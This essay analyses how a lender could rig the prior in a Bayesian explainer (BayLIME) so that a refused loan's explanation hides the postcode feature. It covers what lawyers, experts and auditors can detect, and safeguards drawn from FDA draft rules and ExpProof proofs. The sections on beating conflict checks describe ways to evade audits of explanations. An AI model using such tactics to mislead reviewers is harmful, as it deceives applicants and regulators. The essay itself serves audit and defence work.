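Searching over priors takes much less computation than searching over models. Each attempt at X-hacking requires training a model and computing its SHAP values. An attempt at prior hacking can reuse the queries already made, and with ten features it only requires solving ten linear equations. Often the provider doesn't even need to search, because they can solve BayLIME's formula for a prior that gives the desired explanation.

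A prior is also easier to fine-tune than the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues' directed search failed to demote the top feature within an hour on eight datasets, and a model that did demote it might also have changed other parts of the explanation. The mean and strength of a prior vary continuously, so a bank can adjust them until postcode ranks just below the debt ratio, without changing the rest of the explanation.

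The two methods also have different limits. X-hacking needs redundant features, while a prior can reverse the order of independent ones, as it did for the refused loan. More queries weaken the influence of any fixed prior, but they don't prevent X-hacking, because even an exact SHAP value only describes the model the analyst picked.

An X-hacked explanation can be accurate about its model but mislead people about the world, or about what other models would have shown. To rely on one, a bank would have to make its decisions with the chosen model, which it can't do for an applicant it has already refused. It can still rig a prior after the refusal, and the resulting explanation misdescribes the model that made the decision.

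In an exchange on his blog about trials of social programmes, the statistician Gelman gave the standard defence of priors, that readers can see them. If someone favours a treatment by choosing a prior that assumes it raises earnings by 20%, give or take 10%, the assumption appears in the methods section, where anyone can demand a justification. Another participant, Jon Baron, doubted that readers would notice, since people who already believe in such programmes would find the prior reasonable. Gelman replied that he would still like to see the claim "in black and white" so that he could debate it directly.

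He also pointed out that the stacked prior might improve the result. A trial in Jamaica estimated that an early-childhood programme raised earnings by 42%, with an interval from about 2% to 82%. By the usual formula, the stacked prior would lower the estimate to about 24%, which Gelman would find easier to believe.

Seeing the prior helps only readers who have independent evidence to judge it by. For a social programme, that evidence is the literature on similar programmes. For a bank's private model, the best evidence about postcode's coefficient comes from querying the model, so a reviewer without access cannot dispute a prior mean of zero even when it is reported. A reviewer with access can recompute the explanation under a flat prior and see what changes. A choice among models is harder to challenge in this way, because there is no neutral model to compare it with and the report may not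 mention the alternatives. A report that states its prior may also omit other priors that were tried and discarded.

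## What a human reviewer can detect

A reviewer's chance of noticing the bank's false prior depends mostly on what the bank lets them see. In this example, the refused applicant's lawyer gets only the explanation and its fidelity score. A court's expert also gets the prior and the data estimate, and a regulator's auditor can query the model. The bank has used the settings that moved postcode from 0.10 to 0.033, below the debt ratio's 0.060: a prior mean of zero, a strength λ of 2,000, and 100 queries worth k = 1,000. The loan figures are again calculated from published formulas, while the results from studies of human readers are real measurements.

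### Only the explanation and its score

The lawyer has little reason to object, because debt is an ordinary ground for refusing a loan. The fidelity score looks normal, and she doesn't know what it would have been with a prior chosen in good faith. If she asks the bank to run the explainer again, the debt ratio will nearly always rank above postcode. With BayesLIME, the bank could have inflated the quality score as well.

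US law favors the lawyer, but it doesn't help her find the problem. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official commentary on credit scoring, those reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Postcode still has the second-largest coefficient, at 0.033, so a notice that lists several reasons would include it. To keep it off the notice, the bank would have to push the coefficient lower, which the expert can detect more easily. Attributing postcode's effect to the house-price index would apparently break the requirement to give only scored factors, since the model doesn't use that index. The lawyer can't tell any of this from the notice.

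People who see only an explanation seem to judge it by the features it includes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on 41 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. In an earlier survey, the students had unanimously said that such a model should use neither, and had most wanted it to use past jail terms and missed court dates. Each student then saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

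| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | shown | absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither pair | 97.3% | absent | absent | 70% |
| Explanation with both pairs | 98.9% | shown | shown | 10% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | 98.2% | absent | shown | 88% |

The explanations hardly differed in fidelity, so fidelity can't account for the gap between 10% and 88%. With about ten students per row, the smaller gap between 70% and 88% may be chance. The students weren't asked to look for manipulation and had no means of detecting it, so the result is better evidence of how easily an explanation can gain trust than of how careful the students were.

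Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. If two features are always equal, a model that uses one and an explanation that uses the other agree on every real case. The house-price index could replace postcode in an explanation in the same way.

An explanation can create undeserved trust even if everything in it is accurate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw charts and similar candidates as well. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others,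 and reported more trust than the first group. Nobody fully described the model's rule.

One of the accurate details was that the model was right 93.7% of the time, but the participants didn't know that a model that passed every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time. The lawyer also lacks a baseline for judging her fidelity score. The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust, because ratings of racial fairness differed significantly between groups but ratings for gender, overall bias and ethics did not.

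Readers also seem poor at sensing that an explanation is wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people a simulated classifier whose decisions depended on a peak or a dip somewhere along a wavy line. A heatmap marked the place, but for some people it was partly off target. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted 20 more decisions:

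| Overlap of the heatmap with the right place | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, but the drop from 85% to 70% was significant. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. If this carries over to loans, an applicant's feeling of having understood a refusal is not evidence that the explanation is right. Applicants also see only one explanation and get no practice rounds, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with these participants.

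*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared LIME, SHAP and three other displays of biased models. People who understood a model better trusted it less, largely because they noticed its bias. An honest explanation of the refused loan might lower the applicant's trust in the same way, but the false prior hides the bias the applicant would have noticed.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people accepted a wrong answer from a language model, with 25 people per condition. Explanations that gave only reasons for the answer led to a lot of misplaced trust, and those that gave reasons for and against it led to the least. Printing the flat-prior coefficients beside the bank's might help the lawyer in a similar way, though these experiments didn't test that.

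### Judging the prior by eye

The court's expert can see that the bank expected postcode to have no effect, but would struggle to call that unreasonable, because experienced analysts disagree widely about priors. In *Prior Setting in Practice*, Sarma and Kay (2020) asked 50 researchers to set priors for the same experiment, which tested whether a person's posture affects how much risk they take in a game. Most of the researchers knew Bayesian statistics at least moderately well.

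About half tried to set a "weakly informative" prior on the effect of posture, as is commonly recommended. Such a prior is deliberately vaguer than what the analyst knows. The spreads they chose covered the whole range the software offered, from 0.2 to 1.0. Prior strength, λ, is one over the square of the spread, so the strongest prior was 25 times as strong as the weakest. If experts on loans differed as much, one might accept a λ of 80 for postcode and another 2,000. With a prior mean of zero, the first gives a coefficient of 0.093 and the second 0.033.

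The bank's choice to centre its prior on zero will also look familiar to a reviewer. In follow-up interviews with nine of the researchers, those who knew psychology or its record of failed replications leaned towards narrow priors centred on zero, so that only strong data could convince them of a large effect. This scepticism works against a psychologist who hopes to report an effect, but it helps the bank, which wants postcode to look unimportant.

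Sarma and Kay recruited mostly through Twitter, reached mainly users of one family of software, and tested a single type of model, so the spread might be different among credit analysts. One interviewee reconsidered a prior after seeing it on the scale of the outcome instead of the scale of the coefficient, which suggests a practical step for the loan case. The expert can translate λ = 2,000 into a claim that anyone can question: before making any queries, the bank was 95% sure that a one-standard-deviation change in the postcode score moves the predicted probability of default by less than 4.4 percentage points.

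### The check for prior-data conflict

A reviewer can also compare the prior with the estimate from the data. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) defines a conflict as a case where the prior puts all its weight on values that fit the data badly.

For one coefficient, the check takes a few lines. If the prior is right, the true coefficient scatters around μ0 with variance 1/λ, and the data estimate scatters around the true coefficient with variance 1/k. These errors are independent, so their variances add. The gap between the data estimate and the prior mean, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

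z = |data estimate − μ0| / √(1/λ + 1/k)

For postcode this is 0.10/√(0.0005 + 0.001), or 2.58. If the prior were right, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. Nott and colleagues stress that such a p-value measures surprise, not evidence, so it doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the bank cheated.

*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* applies the same statistic to seven trials of steroids for COVID-19, using the pooled result of the other six as the prior for each trial. The largest trial had a z of 1.24, which the paper describes as very little conflict with that prior.

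The bank's z value of 2.58 for postcode looks bad by comparison, but the expert has ten coefficients to check. The expert could test them jointly by squaring all ten z values and adding them up. If every prior is right, the total exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. Postcode contributes 6.7. Each of the nine accurate priors contributes two-thirds on average, because the bank's means are exact while its λ allows for some error in them. The total is about 12.7, which is below 18.3, so the accurate priors mask the false one. Over many batches of queries, this test would flag the bank's prior about one time in six.

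Testing the coefficients separately is somewhat better. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, the expert must use a threshold of about 2.81 for each of the ten coefficients, which postcode just misses. Postcode would pass in about four batches out of ten. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the expert would wrongly flag at least one feature for 40% of banks whose priors were right.

A more promising approach is to decide in advance which coefficient to test. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) describes checks for particular kinds of conflict. These checks embed the prior in a larger family and measure how quickly the data become more probable as the prior moves away from the original. If only postcode's prior mean may vary, the statistic reduces to the z above, apart from its sign. In a case about discrimination by postcode,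 the expert has a good reason to choose that coefficient beforehand, and the check would then flag the bank in 78% of batches. If the expert picked the coefficient after looking at the gaps, that would be a form of p-hacking.

### How far a prior can move an explanation unnoticed

For any explanation the bank wants, the size of the conflict follows from the formula for working backwards. To reach a target t, the prior mean has to overshoot it by k/λ times the target's distance from the data estimate. The gap between the data estimate and this prior mean is therefore |t − data estimate|·(1 + k/λ). The denominator of z can be written as √((1 + k/λ)/k). Dividing one by the other gives

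z = |t − data estimate|·√(k(1 + k/λ))

The standard error of the data estimate is 1/√k, so |t − data estimate|·√k is the distance the bank has moved the coefficient, counted in standard errors. The factor √(1 + k/λ) is always above 1, so z can never be smaller than that distance. Here is z for the same targets as before, with a last column for a prior so strong that the factor is practically 1:

| Target for postcode | λ = 50 | λ = 500 | λ = 2,000 | Very large λ |
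|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.033 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| −0.03 | 18.8 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

A weaker prior conflicts more with the data because it needs a more extreme mean to reach the same target, so the bank does best with a strong prior and a modest mean. The top row also shows that the bank chose a more extreme prior than it needed. With a prior mean of 0.025 and λ at 2,000, postcode comes out at 0.05, below the debt ratio, and z is under 1.96.

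A provider can therefore move a coefficient by up to about two standard errors without causing a conflict that the expert would notice. The check is weaker with fewer queries, because this margin is ±0.063 with 100 queries but only ±0.02 with 1,000. Putting postcode below the debt ratio requires a shift of 0.04, and with more than about 250 queries no prior can do this without the expert noticing.

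A provider who expects the check has several ways to beat it even within these limits:

- **Understating both precisions.** Halving λ and α together leaves the explanation exactly as it was, but z falls from 2.58 to 1.83. The expert can prevent this by estimating α from the queries' errors, which with 100 queries is accurate to about 15%, but that requires the raw query results.
- **Choosing among batches.** The data estimate varies by chance, and in 22% of batches it lands close enough to zero for the bank's original prior to pass. With ten tries, the bank has a 92% chance of at least one such batch.
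- **Choosing among genuine priors.** If the bank collects sixty honestly produced priors and submits one with a mean of 0.039, z is only 1.6.
- **Using near-duplicate features.** Moving most of postcode's credit to the house-price index produces a z of 0.55, because the queries say so little about how to split the credit between them.

A regulator with many files can detect shifts that are too small for an expert to notice in a single case. Suppose the bank moves postcode by only one standard error for each applicant, always in the same direction. With λ at 2,000, each z is about 1.2, which nobody would question. Across 20 applicants with separate queries, the combined z is 5.5. The regulator would still have to ask why, since an honest mistake in a prior shared by all 20 files would add up in the same way.

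Nott and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that an analysis with no conflict between prior and data can still be sensitive to the choice of prior. They also advise first checking that the model of the data is adequate, which for a local explainer means checking that a straight line fairly describes the black box near the applicant. If there is a conflict, they think the right response depends on its cause. Correcting a prior because its source misreported some figures is legitimate even though the analyst has already seen the data. An expert who finds a z of 2.58 should therefore begin by asking the bank where the zero came from.

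### Asking what prior the claim would need

The expert can also ignore the bank's stated prior and use reverse-Bayes analysis to find what prior the bank's conclusion would require. The bank claims that postcode counts less than the debt ratio. If the debt ratio stays at 0.06 and the data estimate for postcode is 0.10, the claim requires

λ > 0.04k / (0.06 − μ0)

with μ0 below 0.06. Dividing λ by α turns it into a number of queries, which is easier to discuss in court:

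| Prior mean for postcode | Evidence needed if the explanation uses 100 queries | Evidence needed if it uses 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | worth 67 queries | worth 667 queries |
| 0.03 | worth 133 queries | worth 1,333 queries |
| 0.05 | worth 400 queries | worth 4,000 queries |

The expert can then ask the bank for that evidence. A statement in a design document that the model should ignore location is evidence of what the developers intended, and it is hard to see why it should count as much as even 67 measurements of what the model does.

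A related calculation, the Analysis of Credibility, measures how sceptical a person would have to be to remain unconvinced by a finding. According to *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, the analyst takes a prior centred on zero and narrows it until the 95% posterior interval just includes zero. For postcode, that prior puts 95% of its weight between −0.049 and 0.049. The bank's prior is slightly narrower, at ±0.044, so with it a reader couldn't even be confident that postcode had any effect.

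This approach rightly focuses the argument on the evidence for the prior, but it doesn't help against a bank that selects among genuine priors.

### Querying the model

The regulator's auditor doesn't need to rely on the bank's queries. The simplest test is to keep the bank's prior and increase the number of queries. An honest prior for postcode would leave the coefficient near 0.10 throughout, while the false one loses its grip. The last two columns show a bank that raises λ in step with the queries, at 20 per query:

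| Queries | Postcode, λ fixed at 2,000 | z, λ fixed | Postcode, λ rising | z, λ rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.033 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 2.6 | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 4.1 | 0.033 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.098 | 4.4 | 0.033 | 25.8 |

With λ fixed, postcode returns to first place once there are more than 300 queries. If λ rises with the number of queries, the coefficient never changes, and an auditor who looks only at the explanation will conclude that it is stable. The conflict check exposes this, because z keeps growing. Raising λ this way is also unjustified, because λ is supposed to reflect the evidence behind the prior, and running more queries doesn't add to that evidence.

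A better test is to replace the prior with a flat one. With 100 queries, sampling noise would still put the debt ratio above postcode 19% of the time, but this falls to about 2% with 500 queries and about 0.2% with 1,000. At the speed of the BayLIME image experiments, 500 queries would take under two minutes.

There is some evidence that this kind of access helps people as well as formulas. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore the bail model with an interactive tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is close to the 9.1% of students who trusted it after seeing its real rules, but six people are too few to give more than weak evidence.

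*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that checking local explanations can take an enormous number of cases, but its auditor works under much tighter restrictions than the regulator. This auditor, which might be a consumer group that collects letters from applicants, receives a random sample of real cases, with the model's yes-or-no decision and the explanation given for each. It can't choose the cases or make up new ones.

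An explanation in their framework consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model on more than some fraction γ of the real cases in the region. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who happen to fall inside its region. The important quantity is therefore the locality, m, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region. (They write it as λ, which here already means prior strength.)

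Their lower bound says that the auditor needs more than

c₀ / (ε·m^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where ε is the larger of two tolerances for error and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. With fewer cases, for any method of auditing, there is some model and some explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. For a small ε, the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/m. The proof assumes that γ is below 1/3, that both tolerances are below 1/48, that m is very small compared with the tolerances, and that the data include some continuously varying feature. It doesn't need an unusual population or a complicated explainer, but it is a worst-case result, so some explainers will be easier to audit.

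There is also a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/m, where m is the share of cases an explanation covers, so the number needed depends on how local the explanation is. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, a group with 10,000 letters will almost certainly have no second case to test it on.

Regions can be that small in practice. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle one differently. Any linear explanation within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That upper limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and less than one in a billion with twenty.

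Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say their framework covers LIME because LIME implicitly fits a linear rule in a neighbourhood. BayLIME does the same. The framework does not cover SHAP because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes. They say that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

The bound does not apply to the regulator's auditor, who creates perturbations around the applicant. Every query then falls in the relevant neighbourhood, so 500 queries are enough whether that neighbourhood contains one real applicant in ten or one in a billion. The auditor also checks only two coefficients for one person, rather than the quality of a whole set of explanations. This fits the paper's conclusion that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model.

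Rerunning the explainer also has limits. The auditor has to know the bank's kernel width and how it draws perturbations, or the results won't be comparable. The model the auditor queries has to be the one that refused the loan, and it has to treat perturbed inputs the same way it treats real applicants. If the flat prior puts postcode first, the auditor has shown that the bank's ranking depended on its prior, but not why the bank chose that prior.

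| Access | Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and fidelity score | Plausibility, fit and stability | Absurd coefficients or a very poor fit | Most modest false priors, some of which improve the score |
| Prior and data estimate | Conflict check on one coefficient chosen in advance | Moves of more than about two standard errors | Smaller moves, near-duplicates, selected batches or priors |
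| Prior and data estimate | Joint conflict check on all coefficients | Many wrong priors, or one that is badly wrong | One false prior among accurate ones |
| Data estimate and its precision | Reverse-Bayes analysis | Claims that need evidence the provider doesn't have | Real evidence that the provider selected |
| Queries to the model | More queries with the same prior | A false prior of fixed strength | A prior strength that rises with the queries |
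| Queries to the model | Flat prior with enough queries | Rankings that depend on the prior | The provider's motive, or a substituted model |
| Random sample of decisions and explanations | Comparison with other cases in the same region | Poor explanations that cover large regions | Poor explanations that cover very small regions |

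## Countermeasures: rules for priors in drug trials and proofs of computation

A drug company can make a weak drug look effective by starting from an optimistic prior, much as the bank made postcode look unimportant by starting from zero. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted rules about where such priors may come from. Cryptographers have worked on another problem, that an applicant can't tell whether the bank ran the explainer it claims.

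### The FDA's draft rules

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft guidance for trials whose main result comes from a Bayesian analysis. The FDA announced it on January 12, 2026, to meet a commitment under the law that lets the agency charge drug companies fees, and asked for comments by March 13. There seems to be no final version as of late 2026. The FDA's web page marks it "Not for implementation", and the trade newsletter Clinical Leader still called it a draft in June, in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). Even a final version wouldn't be legally binding, though companies seeking drug approval would have good reason to follow it.

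In a Bayesian drug trial, success usually means that Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. A prior that favors the drug raises this probability and can turn a failed trial into a success. The FDA still allows informative priors. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a main trial that formally borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) argues that the central message for companies is how much justification the FDA expects, not merely that it allows Bayesian methods.

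The draft recommends that the company:

- fix the whole prior in the trial protocol and justify it, including how it chose its sources, which ones it left out and why
- state how much the prior influences the result, and compare it with a prior that contains almost no information
- simulate the trial many times to see how often it would reach a wrong conclusion
- repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors
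- plan for prior-data conflict, and simulate cases in which the prior is wrong

### Fixing a prior when the provider owns the model

Fixing the prior in advance works in a drug trial because the data don't exist yet. The bank's model already exists, so the bank can run 5,000 private queries on Monday, register a prior on Tuesday and make the 100 official queries on Wednesday. The registration would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the bank chose the prior without knowing roughly what the official queries would show.

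The FDA recognises a milder form of this problem. Its draft guidance says that when a company borrows from earlier trials, choosing the borrowing method before seeing their results can help. It also warns that reanalysing finished studies can build lucky results into the prior. The equivalent for an explainer would be to fix the prior before anyone trains the model. That would keep the bank from fitting the prior to the model, but the bank could then base the prior only on older models and the developers' intentions, and it would have to repeat the process each time it retrained the model.

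Registration still has some value. A bank that registers one prior for all its refusals can't later invent a special one for an applicant who threatens to sue. But the bank in the example wants postcode to look unimportant for everyone, so it would register a prior mean of zero.

The number of explanations is another difficulty. The FDA expects discussions about a prior to take time and recommends a meeting before any complex trial begins, which is reasonable for a trial that takes years. But if a bank refused 10,000 people a month and a reviewer spent an hour on each prior, the bank's explanations would require about 60 full-time reviewers. A regulator would instead have to approve the rule that generates the priors and check only a sample of the priors.

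Drug rules also guard against the opposite bias. A drug company usually wants to show a large effect, so the FDA looks hardest at priors that borrow favourable evidence and treats sceptical priors, which doubt very large effects, as a form of caution. The bank wants to show that postcode has a small effect, so a regulator who copied the drug rules without noticing this difference might mistake a prior mean of zero for the cautious choice.

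### Stating the prior's influence

The demand for a statement of influence carries over to explainers with little change. The FDA suggests reporting what the prior would estimate with no data at all, and how many patients' worth of information it contains. The second figure is the effective sample size. For the refused loan, with a prior strength λ of 2,000 and a noise precision α of 10, the bank would report that its prior

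- puts postcode at 0 and the debt ratio at 0.06 before any queries,
- is worth 200 queries, against 100 real ones, and
- supplies two-thirds of the information behind each coefficient.

The prior ranks the debt ratio first before anyone has queried the model, and it outweighs the queries by two to one. A reader can see this problem without knowing what λ means. The FDA has a similar concern about trials in children. If a company gave the adult results full weight, they could meet the criterion for success on their own and outweigh whatever the children's trial found. In the draft, the FDA therefore often prefers a prior with the same centre but a wider spread.

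A single figure for the prior's influence can be misleading when two features are near-duplicates. In the earlier example, a λ of 100 was enough to move most of postcode's credit to the house-price index. Compared with the queries' weight of k = 1,000, this prior appears to supply only 9% of the information. But the queries carry a weight of just 20 on how to split the credit between the two features, so the prior supplies 83% of the information about the split. A useful report would give the prior's share for the disputed comparison as well as for each coefficient.

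### Simulating wrong rankings

Simulation may be the most useful of the FDA's demands, because a reviewer who knows the prior and the number of queries can do it without access to the model. The reviewer assumes some true coefficients, simulates many batches of queries, and counts how often the explanation ranks the features in the wrong order. The figures in the table are calculated for the loan example, with the debt ratio's true coefficient fixed at 0.06 and postcode's varied.

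| True coefficient of postcode | Debt ratio wrongly first, no prior | Debt ratio wrongly first, bank's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 33% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 96% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 75% |
| 0.20 | under 1% | 33% |
| 0.25 | under 1% | 6% |

Under the bank's prior, the explanation is more likely to be right than wrong only if postcode matters more than three times as much as the debt ratio. A regulator could reject the prior on this basis before the bank explains any refusals.

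The outcome depends on which true values go into the simulation. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final analysis, from the design prior, which generates the simulation's true values. It wants companies to consider pessimistic design priors too. If the bank used its own prior for both, postcode would truly outrank the debt ratio in fewer than one in 250 simulated cases, and the error rate would look very low. The reviewer should therefore choose the range of true values.

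An honest provider could object that any strong prior will perform badly in a simulation that assumes it is wrong. Even if a prior mean of 0.10 for postcode were accurate, it would fail a simulation that set the true coefficient to 0.03, wrongly ranking postcode first about 87% of the time. Similarly, the FDA advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, because a company that borrows evidence of a benefit is already assuming that there is one. So the simulation can't show bad faith, but a reviewer can use it to see how wrong the explanation will be if the prior is wrong, and then decide how much evidence to ask for.

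A requirement to repeat the analysis with other priors is easier to evade. The bank could report results only for λ between 1,000 and 4,000. Postcode's importance would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 across that range, but the debt ratio would always come first, so the bank could call the ranking robust. The FDA asks for a range of reasonable alternative priors and says that an analysis with almost no prior information is often helpful. That last analysis should be compulsory for explainers.

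### A prior that gives way to the data

The FDA also describes priors that weaken automatically when the data contradict them. One is the mixture prior, which combines a narrow prior based on outside evidence with a wide one that carries little information. The company chooses each part's starting weight. After the trial, Bayes' theorem shifts weight toward the part that predicted the data better.

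BayLIME doesn't offer mixture priors, but the calculation for one coefficient is short. Suppose the mixture's narrow part is the bank's prior for postcode, and its wide part is also centred on zero. The queries still give 0.10.

| Starting weight on the bank's prior | Standard deviation of the wide part | Reported coefficient of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.058 |
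| 50% | 1 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.040 |

In the first row, the mixture would have stopped the bank, because postcode stays well above the debt ratio's 0.06. An honest provider would lose little, because the weight on a narrow prior centred on 0.10 would rise from 50% to 73% when the queries matched it.

The other rows show that the bank could still get the explanation it wanted if it chose the mixture's settings. It could raise the starting weight to 90%, but a reviewer would probably notice that. The last row is harder to spot because a standard deviation of 10 seems to leave almost every result open. It spreads the wide part's probability so thinly that a result near 0.10 gets less probability than under the bank's narrow prior, so most of the weight moves to the bank's prior. The FDA acknowledges that such methods have more settings to specify and that the weights are difficult to choose.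 A regulator would need to set both the weight and the width.

### How ExpProof proves an explanation

The FDA also asks for the code and random seeds behind a Bayesian analysis so it can reproduce the results. A bank that regards its model as a trade secret won't give applicants the equivalent. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a substitute based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. They present it as a response to Bordt and colleagues' argument that explanations fail when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests.

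The procedure uses a commitment, a short string that works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about its contents, but whoever published it can't change them later.

1. Before taking any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends the bank their data and a random number of their own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns it into random-looking values. These values determine the perturbations.
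4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof, and the applicant's software checks the proof against the commitments.

Each side supplies half of the randomness, so the bank can't keep rerunning the explainer to get a convenient batch. The conflict check alone didn't prevent this, and ten private attempts gave the bank a 92% chance of a batch in which its false prior looked acceptable. The commitment to the weights also lets an outside auditor confirm, rather than trust, that the model behind the explanation is the one that made the decision.

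The public configuration lists the model's architecture, the type of sampling, the kernel and its width, a penalty on the coefficients, and the permitted numerical error. (Yadav and colleagues call the penalty α, but it isn't the noise precision.) The proof shows that the bank followed this configuration, ran the committed model on the applicant and every perturbation, and reported the largest coefficients of the resulting linear model.

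Doing all of this inside a proof would be slow, so ExpProof checks the answer to the regression instead of solving it again. Its version of LIME minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the coefficients' absolute sizes, which is called the lasso. Every lasso problem has a companion, the dual problem, whose value never exceeds the minimum of the original. If the bank's coefficients give a value of p and its solution to the dual gives d, the minimum lies between d and p. The proof only has to show that the dual solution is valid and that p − d is smaller than the permitted error.

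Yadav and colleagues tested the system on two credit datasets and one census dataset, with 300 perturbations per explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and then explains the model there.

| Model | Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
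| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

These figures are for the version with Gaussian sampling and no closeness weights. For neural networks, the slowest version of ordinary LIME took about a minute and a half.

An applicant could check such a proof on almost any device. The bank would need about eight days of server time to prove 10,000 explanations at 1.17 minutes each. The test server had 64 processors, though the code wasn't specially written to use them in parallel. A larger concern is that the tested models were small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, compared with 1,000 in the forest that Ribeiro and colleagues explained. Proofs for a large commercial model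 would presumably take much longer, but the experiments don't show how much longer.

To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues sampled 1,000 points around each of 50 inputs and counted how often the linear explanation and the model predicted the same class. The four versions of ordinary LIME had similar scores, with considerably overlapping error bars, and raising the number of perturbations from 300 to 5,000 improved the scores. Proofs therefore don't seem to require a much worse explanation, although rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places reduced accuracy by about 1%. But this score only measures whether the predicted classes match, so an explanation can score well while attributing most of a prediction to the wrong feature.

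### What a prior would add to the proof

ExpProof already includes one kind of prior, because its lasso penalty pulls every coefficient toward zero in the same way, but it has no setting for an expected coefficient. To cover BayLIME, its public configuration would need to include a prior mean μ0 for every feature, the prior strength λ and the noise precision α.

The calculation itself might be easier to prove than the lasso. BayLIME's coefficients β solve a set of linear equations:

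(λI + αXᵀWX)β = λμ0 + αXᵀWy

The proof could substitute the reported coefficients into the left side and check that the two sides nearly match. If the two sides differ by a vector of length r, the coefficients are off by at most r/λ. For example, if λ is 2,000 and r is 2, the coefficients are off by at most 0.001. Nobody appears to have built this, so the proving time is unknown.

Some versions would be harder to prove. If the software fits α to the queries, the proof has to cover that step too. If μ0 comes from 200 earlier explanations, the bank has to prove that it computed and averaged them properly. At the speeds above, this would take about four hours, but only once for each prior. If those explanations already had proofs, the bank would only have to prove the average.

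The prior must also be public. ExpProof lets the provider either publish its settings or commit to them while keeping them secret. With a secret prior, an applicant would know that the bank hadn't changed the prior since committing to it, but not that the prior put postcode at zero.

Even with a public prior, the proof would have certified the bank's explanation, because the bank used a prior mean of zero and a λ of 2,000, and those settings give 0.033. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for models. If someone trains a model to discriminate while producing innocent explanations, ExpProof will correctly prove those explanations. Similarly, it can prove that the bank used its declared prior but not that the prior was fair.

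Such a proof would still have helped the applicant's lawyer, who in the earlier example saw only the explanation and a fidelity score. She would now have the prior and a guarantee that the bank had used it. The number of perturbations would also be public. With the 300 perturbations used in the experiments, the bank's prior would leave postcode and the debt ratio tied at 0.060, so the bank would have to declare a stronger prior.

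### Publishing the flat-prior result

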